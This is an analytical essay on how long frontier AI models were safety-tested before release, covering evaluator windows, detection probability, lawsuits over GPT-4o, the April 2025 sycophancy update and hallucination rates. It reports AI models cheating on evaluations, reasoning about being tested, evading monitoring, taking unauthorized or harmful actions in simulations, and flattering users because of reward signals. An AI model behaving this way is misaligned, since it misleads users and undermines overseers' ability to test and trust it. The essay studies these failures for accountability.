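Evaluators' own statements are more reliable than anonymous accounts of how rushed a process felt. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and evaluators had published. Claude did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list may contain some mistakes, but most entries quote an evaluator's report or a system card (a developer's published safety report on a model).

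| Model | Release | Testers | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 10 weeks before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
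| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing windows varied after GPT-4 rather than shrinking steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. The common comparison between six months and a few days exaggerates the change, because the six months covered the whole evaluation of GPT-4, while each later figure covers one group's work. The window for GPT-4o was one week or about ten weeks, depending on which tests one counts. Developers also release models more often now, and a small update to a well-tested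 model may not need months of new tests.

Even so, most of these windows are short by evaluators' and regulators' standards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, but spent three weeks evaluating it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious problems. They can run existing tests and try simple attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that went wrong. The paper also describes a drawback of longer windows. If the developer keeps changing the model over a four-week window, the testers end up examining something rather different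 from what the public gets.

A short testing window can prevent an outside assessment. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo received a first version of the model 12 days before the release and a second version two days after that. It decided not to give any formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time.

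Testing time is less well documented for later releases in 2026. METR (2026) described in detail the access OpenAI gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but not how long that access lasted. OpenAI slowed the release of its next major model, Astra, because of the model's hacking abilities.

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, took unauthorized actions during its tests. The article gives no reason for Anthropic's decision, so it provides no evidence that competition was the cause.

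Miclchen's list has no testing window for any xAI model, or for any Google model since Gemini 1.5 Pro. The list includes only published windows, so outsiders may well have tested these models too. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, a company that never discloses its windows can't be criticized for shortening them.

Evaluators are not entirely free to complain. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves what outside assessors publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR said this review had not changed the conclusions of its GPT-5.6 Sol report. If anything, METR's published remark about its short time with o3 is more credible because OpenAI has this power of approval.

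### Releases that came before their safety reports

In early 2025 OpenAI twice launched a product before publishing a safety report on it, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). It launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February, and the model GPT-4.1 on 14 April, a few days after the Financial Times story about testing.

A late report is weak evidence of late testing, because a company may finish its tests and then take weeks to write them up. But outsiders can't tell at the time whether the tests are finished, so early users have to rely on the company's word. Outside red teamers did keep testing GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch, although they may have spent that time on features that OpenAI had not yet released, such as voice.

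### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose a model fails in a fraction *r* of its conversations. The chance that any one conversation goes well is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* independent conversations all go well is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. So the chance that testers see the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

This gives very different results for common and rare failures:

| How often the failure occurs | 100 conversations | 10,000 conversations | 260,000 conversations |
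|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 93% |

Testers need about 3/*r* conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a fraction *r* of conversations. That is 60 conversations for a failure that occurs once in 20 conversations, and 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000.

A tester who holds 20 short conversations an hour can finish 160 in an eight-hour day. That tester would probably find the 1-in-20 failure on the first day, and almost certainly before lunch on the second. At the same pace, holding 260,000 conversations would take 325 testers a working week. Short testing can therefore explain why a developer missed a rare failure, but not why it missed a common one.

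The formula supports OpenAI's point about automation because it depends on the number of conversations, not the number of days. A program that runs 260,000 conversations overnight is as likely to trigger the failure as a large team that takes a week to run the same number.

By the same arithmetic, the 160,000 hours that Google's employees may have spent on Bard, at 20 conversations an hour, would amount to 3.2 million conversations. Even a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear in about 32 of them.

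Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 are a more recent example. In a simulation, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict behavior in the real world. A failure that occurs in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. It could therefore be found without the UK's testers, who lacked access, though they might have found something rarer.

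Users often find a fault within hours of a launch, but this doesn't justify critics' conclusion that the developer barely tested the product. OpenAI estimated that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If each of them had only one conversation, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would occur 5,000 times in a week, and some of those users would post it online. Testers who had held 10,000 conversations would have had a 90% chance of never seeing it. To judge whether the developer should have known, we would need to know how often the failure occurs, which a collection of alarming screenshots can't show.

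### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that testers hold the same kinds of conversation as users. If they don't, testing can completely miss a failure that is common among users.

The *First Amended Complaint* in Raine v. OpenAI alleges a gap of this kind. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. The complaint cites the GPT-5 system card as evidence that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single prompts, where each test consisted of one harmful request and one answer. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations with several exchanges, it scored 73.5%.

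If those figures are right, no number of single prompts would have revealed the problem, but ten longer conversations would have had a 95% chance of revealing it. OpenAI would have needed a different test but little extra time. However, the longer conversations may also have been harder in other ways. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, so it may not apply to the version launched in May 2024.

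OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The complaint treats this as an admission, but it concedes that OpenAI may have learned of the problem only after launching GPT-4o. But the general risk was already public. Microsoft's trouble with long Bing Chat sessions in February 2023 had given OpenAI reason to test long conversations 15 months before the launch.

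Testers must also recognize a failure when they see it. An insult is obvious, but a slightly too flattering reply may look fine on its own, and this difficulty became important with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If a failure occurs in 1 conversation in 20 but testers notice it only a tenth of the time, they catch it in an average of 1 conversation in 200, and the chance that 100 conversations will expose it falls from 99% to 39%.

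GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, so METR considered neither figure robust. More days of testing would not settle how to count the cheating.

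METR also found that the model often reasoned about being in a test. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will fail less often in testing than in use, and the formula's result will be too optimistic. METR thought evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether future models had merely learned to evade monitoring. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to those systems while they are in use.

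Dangerous capabilities are a separate problem because testers have to find out what the model could do for a skilled and persistent user. That may require building special tools and trying many approaches. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), another summary of the Financial Times story, reports that testers discovered some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would have missed them.

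Finally, a developer that finds a failure still has to work out the cause, change the model and test it again, and the second round of tests can take longer than the first. To be 95% confident that a fix has reduced the failure's rate to below 1 in 100,000 conversations, testers would need to run about 300,000 conversations without seeing it once. They would also have to check that the fix had not caused new problems.

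A short testing window can leave even a common failure in a product. If testers find it on Monday and the launch is on Friday, the developer may not have time to fix it. But the developer knows about the failure and could delay the launch, so launching on schedule means accepting the risk.

Outside testers can't force that choice. After OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that a company doesn't have to listen to the evaluators it invites.

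### Whether rivals set the dates

A short testing window is evidence of competitive pressure only if a rival was the reason for it. The Financial Times' sources for its story on o3 said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources may have been in a position to know, but summaries of the story don't connect o3's release date to a particular competitor's launch.

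The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May after learning in the spring that Google would unveil a new version of its Gemini model on 14 May. It also alleges that he "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time for red teaming.

The claim that a rival caused OpenAI to move the launch date is so far only an allegation, though OpenAI's documents would be conclusive evidence if they confirmed it. The complaint relies partly on the Post's reporting for the week of testing, but the Post's article does not mention Google's event or a request that Altman refused. It also does not support the complaint's statement that OpenAI compressed "months" of planned evaluation into that week. GPT-4o's release on 13 May fits the allegation, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had always planned a May launch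 and picked the day that would annoy Google most.

The complaint also blurs the difference between tests for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and tests of how ChatGPT would treat a suicidal teenager. OpenAI squeezed the first kind into a week, and another month of those tests would probably have made no difference to Adam Raine. A later launch might have helped only if OpenAI had used the time to test long, emotional conversations.

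The Raines sued in San Francisco in August 2025. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would examine whether OpenAI had rushed out a dangerous product "to try to win the AI race". In December, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had submitted chat transcripts to the court under seal and that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The transcripts may show how the product failed, but not why OpenAI chose its launch date.

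Other families have made similar claims. In February 2026 one of their cases joined others in a coordinated proceeding in the same court, according to Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group. The Carrier complaint, from June 2026, repeats the charge that Altman overruled his safety team because he feared falling behind, and quotes the same anonymous remark about the launch party. In October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their suits as sharing large identical passages. The number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the allegation is true. A launch plan from early 2024 would be much better evidence, and lawyers in any of these cases could ask for one.

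OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 is a better-documented response to a rival, although the company denies that the rival determined the date. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro in November to wide praise. About two weeks later, Altman declared his own code red to prioritize improving ChatGPT. Press reports said OpenAI then brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward, although some staff wanted more time.

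Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She said the model had been in development for many months. OpenAI executives added that selected customers had been trying it for "several weeks", which would mean it was finished before the code red.

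These statements could all be true even if a company finished a model in November, planned to release it in January, and then released it in December because of a competitor. The customers who tried GPT-5.2, including the software companies Notion and Box, were testing its performance rather than its safety, so their several weeks of use don't count as safety testing.

OpenAI's code red is weaker evidence than Google's was in 2022. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds to focus on one goal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Google's came with slides about accepting more risk and speeding up ethics reviews, and nothing similar has emerged from OpenAI. OpenAI's code red even delayed some of its other products by taking staff and computing power from them.

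The reported disagreement over GPT-5.2 was about product quality, not a safety failure that testers had found. Simo said the model was safer than its predecessors on almost every measure, including how it responded to users at risk of self-harm. If the reports are right, OpenAI's staff had less time to improve GPT-5.2 because of Gemini 3, but the reports give no reason to think OpenAI knowingly shipped a dangerous fault to release the model sooner.

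## Launch checks that recorded a known failure without stopping it

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 shows that a failure can get through a full review even when some testers notice it. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its unusually detailed postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), attributes the failure to the company's tests and judgment and does not mention a shortage of time.

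### Which checks could stop a launch

According to the postmortem, OpenAI ran four kinds of check on a new version of a model:

- Offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model to measure things like math, coding, personality and general usefulness.
- Spot checks by experts, who talked with the model and judged whether it felt helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Staff called these "vibe checks".
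- Safety evaluations, which mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help, but also covered answers on topics such as suicide and health.
- A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as "blocking". Even among these, it used its measures of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. A version could fail the review for giving a poisoner too much help, but could pass even when OpenAI had recorded that it misled ordinary users more often than its predecessor.

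OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a week before GPT-4o's original launch. It reserved such tests, and red teaming, for frontier models and risky new features. It expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", so the update probably went through neither. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Google's readiness scores for Bard had at least included a target for fairness, and managers had to argue for lowering it.

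### How the fault arose

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

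An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad business idea, and the model can reply honestly or flatter the user. The main signal gives the honest reply 0.9 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.95. If ratings make up 25% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.69. Above 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, and training pushes the model toward flattery. At 50%, it leads by 0.78 to 0.70. Two changes that each added 25 percentage points to the ratings' share would therefore look harmless in separate tests but cause the fault together.

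The software developer Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the thumbs data this way before, since it had been collecting it for years. But OpenAI had already been training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. A Wall Street Journal report of December 2025, which Low (2025) republished as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, says these choices were a large part of why people liked GPT-4o. People who worked on the model told the Journal that engineers kept relying on such data for later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

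If those accounts are right, OpenAI had been warned about both the fault and its cause. The sources were anonymous and spoke after the failure, but there was a similar warning in a 2023 Anthropic study, cited by Georgetown Law, which found that models trained to predict people's preferences often favor convincing sycophantic answers. Georgetown Law also quotes OpenAI's head of model behavior, who told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used their feedback.

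ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives with each conversation, may have made the problem worse. Fortune (2025) reported a well-known hacker's claim that the prompt in the April update included an instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI's postmortem does not list this among the causes, although the company's first fix was to change the system prompt.

### How the update passed its review

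The offline evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good, but the A/B tests were a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge whether people liked it. If the model had learned to win approval through flattery, that flattery would have improved its test results.

There are two accounts of what the expert testers said. OpenAI's account is that some indicated the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

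The second account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the republished version of a November 2025 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It describes how engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

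Both accounts could be true if staff named the problem on Slack but left it out of their formal test reports. OpenAI wrote its account within a week and had reason to make the warning sound vague. The employees gave theirs about seven months later, after several families had sued the company, and may have remembered the warning as clearer than it was. The Slack channel's messages and creation date would show which account is more accurate.

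The testers' warning reached the people who approved the launch. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it called "the wrong call". This admission is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in the same document that "We didn't catch this before launch". Its testers had caught the fault at least in part, but its managers probably did not understand how severe it would be. No equally direct admission about Bing Chat is public.

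OpenAI had little excuse for not knowing about this type of failure. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher had identified the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behavior to avoid. OpenAI was working on its own tests for this when HH came out.

In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said this put the new behavior "on our radar". The emails are weaker evidence than the experts' objections that OpenAI was warned, because the writers were delighted and someone had to recognize their delight as a symptom of a problem.

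### The return to a version with a milder form of the fault

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure, and it changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

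OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March. Yet Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have been worse at math, science and coding.

Restoring GG was a clearer case of accepted risk than launching HH. OpenAI's leaders knew by then how badly users could react to sycophancy, and they kept a sycophantic version for its other abilities. GG was less sycophantic than HH, and OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt to reduce the problem. But OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later acknowledged that a system prompt has a more limited effect on a model's behavior than further training.

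The distinction between the two versions also affects how much harm can be blamed on the April launch. The Times found that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These conversations took place throughout the spring and summer, but HH was available for less than a week, so it cannot account for most of them. OpenAI and some outside experts also say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

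### Whether competition explains the decision

OpenAI does not say in its postmortem that a rival influenced the launch, and the Times does not identify a competing product that HH was meant to respond to. OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than Google did after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT users already had GG, so OpenAI would have lost only the extra use HH brought in.

OpenAI cared about that extra use. By the time Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the April update, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. He told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had hired a company to track such figures. Some colleagues had objected, asking why it mattered whether people used the product. ChatGPT was then well ahead of other chatbots, which suggests OpenAI would have watched these numbers even without strong competitors. It needed growth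 to justify its valuation and raise billions of dollars from investors.

However, user preference partly measures success against rivals. According to the Journal, OpenAI paid close attention to LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Before GPT-4o's original launch, versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on user preferences improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but an anonymous version did far better on LM Arena than OpenAI had expected. A company that wants to lead such a ranking has to please people more than its rivals do, and flattery is one way to do that. This makes it plausible that competition shaped how OpenAI trained its models, even if no rival affected the decision about HH.

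The most explicit evidence of competitive pressure is from October 2025. Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He said the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

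The October memo cannot explain a launch that took place about six months earlier. It shows that OpenAI linked competition to engagement after the failure, but leaves open whether managers had made the same link in April. Competition had increased in the meantime, as Google released a popular image generator in August and its Gemini app briefly replaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. OpenAI had also declared an earlier code orange in the spring, to put more resources into fixing sycophancy.

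In his December "code red" memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. He was asking staff to rely more on the type of data that had contributed to the April failure, and this time everyone involved knew the danger. OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and balanced it with expert review. If so, the risk was smaller than before, but a rival's success had given OpenAI a reason to take it.

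There is little evidence from before the launch, which would be more useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025, in which OpenAI planned to make ChatGPT a "super assistant" that would compete even with human interaction. The paper is evidence of a broad ambition to grow rather than of a response to a particular launch.

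The lawsuits do not resolve the question either. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the charge that Altman overruled his safety team because of competition, but that charge concerns GPT-4o's first launch, not the April update. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states that sued in October 2026 treat sycophancy as a way to manipulate users and increase engagement. That allegation is about growth and would make sense even if OpenAI had no competitors.

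OpenAI's later treatment of GPT-4o also fits a growth motive. When the company replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. By then OpenAI had a test for sycophancy, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. The model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026). OpenAI therefore sold a model with a failure it had measured for about six months, because customers wanted that model. Some of them might otherwise have left for a competitor, but the reports describe their attachment to GPT-4o, not threats to switch.

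Messages from the April launch meetings could separate rivalry from a general wish for growth by showing whether managers discussed a particular competitor or only usage and revenue. The history of OpenAI's daily-use targets would also help. If managers raised a target soon after a rival's launch and cited that launch as the reason, that would be strong evidence of release pressure.

Investigators may obtain some of this. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states for records on how the company keeps users engaged and for details about sycophancy (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*).

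### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. In April, it had made the mistake of launching under those conditions.

OpenAI later added the missing tests. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores in training. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says this update cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. The company then added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch review.

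But OpenAI continued to release models that had done worse than earlier ones on some of its safety tests:

| Release | What the tests recorded | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The main chat model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content | Judged the sexual content to be of low severity and promised improvements |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance | Promised to keep investigating |
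| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm and sexual content | Cited tests with real users and other safeguards in ChatGPT |

These releases do not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. A check can block a launch only if some result counts as failing, and a small decline may still pass. OpenAI built the tests from conversations that its models had handled badly, so the scores exaggerate how often ordinary users meet a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 on the same measures. However, neither that document nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a score that would have stopped the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the model passed the check or OpenAI only recorded the result.

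GPT-5.3 Instant is the closest parallel to the April 2025 update, because OpenAI again had a worrying test result and a reassuring trial with users. The trial was better designed this time, because OpenAI looked for bad responses about self-harm, and found no increase, whereas in 2025 it had looked at whether people liked the model. It had also started to simulate long conversations before launch. Between GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant, the share of replies in these simulations that followed OpenAI's policies rose from 95.2% to 99.2% on emotional reliance and fell from 100% to 98.5% on mental health.

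Still, a small trial is a weak test for a rare failure. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations with the old version contains a dangerous reply, and the new version makes such replies 50% more common. With 100,000 conversations on each version, OpenAI would expect about 10 dangerous replies from the old one and 15 from the new one. A difference of five could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had warned when it released GPT-5.1 that A/B measurements of this kind have wide error bars. So finding no increase gave OpenAI little reason to set aside the worse test result.

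Outsiders also know less about sycophancy than they did in August 2025. The document for GPT-5 had a section on it, but those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 Instant do not. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, the date of its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and replaced it about four weeks later. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes a research lead at the company who said the new version was better on sycophancy, among other things. So OpenAI was still paying attention to the problem, but this does not show whether anyone objected to the first version before its launch. If OpenAI held back and retrained a version because of a bad result, the public would not normally hear about it.

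OpenAI has since introduced a blocking check on its most capable models for the model's own behavior rather than misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes an alignment evaluation that could stop even the company's own staff from using a model. OpenAI also recorded that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to try. The company released Astra anyway, reasoning that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions and that OpenAI had added more monitoring.

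## Whether more time would have removed the failures

Some of these failures had no complete fix, so developers would have shipped them even with a later release date. This is the best argument against blaming haste, but it applies mainly to false answers. Microsoft could limit Bing Chat's hostility by capping conversations, and OpenAI could withdraw a sycophantic update, but no developer in 2023 could make a chatbot that was both generally useful and always right.

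### Why false answers persist

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. To write only true statements, it would have to tell them apart from plausible false ones, which is sometimes impossible. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones.

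The paper derives a lower bound from this. Suppose someone used the model to sort an even mix of true and false statements. If there are far more ways to be wrong than right, the model will make false statements after this stage at least about twice as often as it would make sorting errors. So a model that would sort 10% of the statements wrongly will make false statements at least about 20% of the time.

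Kalai and colleagues argue, against the common view, that hallucination is avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, did arithmetic and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. So developers could have stopped false answers, but only by giving up most of what users wanted.

The second stage could correct this, but the usual tests reward guessing. A model that is 30% sure of an answer scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it replies "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess would score minus six on average.

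"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. This suggests that competition for test scores contributes to hallucination. On those nine tests, a model that admits ignorance will score worse than an otherwise identical rival that guesses, and delaying the launch wouldn't change that.

### Error rates in 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they should not. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. On the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of difficult factual questions introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by two models at 11% and 14%.

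Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, was 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model got about 22% wrong and guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered at most about half the questions correctly. Even the best models of 2026 therefore face a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer false statements.

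They are still much better than their predecessors. The highest net score in the October 2026 version was 54, whereas Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models of November 2025 scored slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

Judging by these figures, a delay of a few months in early 2023 would probably have done little to reduce false answers. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, the best models still gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones on hard questions. A developer that had waited for hallucination to become rare would have waited years, and would probably have had to convince its investors that it still planned to offer a chatbot.

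### AI Overviews had a year of trials

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine writes and places above ordinary results, are a useful test of whether lack of time was the problem. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States in May 2024, after an opt-in trial of about a year. Users soon found Overviews that recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza and answered a question about how many rocks to eat as if it were serious.

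About two weeks after the launch, Google's blog post *AI Overviews* explained what had gone wrong. Google said it had tested the feature extensively, with red teaming, samples of typical searches and trials on a share of real traffic, but that there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. There was little serious writing on the subject, so the Overview relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue suggestion came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google also said that many of the other screenshots, including some about smoking while pregnant, were fake.

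This explanation is partly convincing. If nobody had asked about eating rocks during the trial, another year of the same trial would probably not have exposed the answer. Google also said it had found content policy violations, such as harmful or obscene answers, on fewer than one in 7 million unique searches with Overviews. At that rate, testers would need about 21 million different searches for a 95% chance of seeing one. But Google's figure covers only the violations it found, and it leaves out wrong answers that didn't break a policy.

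However, testers didn't have to think of the question about rocks. They only had to check how the system handled jokes, which are common on the internet. By the time of the blog post, Google had made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and forum posts and better detection of nonsensical questions. If Google could do that in two weeks, it could have done it during the trial year. It had enough time but lacked the right test, or a strict enough rule about when to show an Overview.

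The repairs did not fix the problem either. On 12 June, Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, still called glue on pizza a "persistent" recommendation. 9to5Google reported that searching for how much glue to add to pizza again produced the advice, this time drawn from news reports about the original mistake. Google had stopped showing Overviews for searches known to cause problems, but the system evidently still couldn't recognize bad advice when it came from a respectable source.

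Nearly two years of public use reduced the errors without eliminating them. For The New York Times, the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The questions are also unusually hard, so the error rate for ordinary searches may well be lower.

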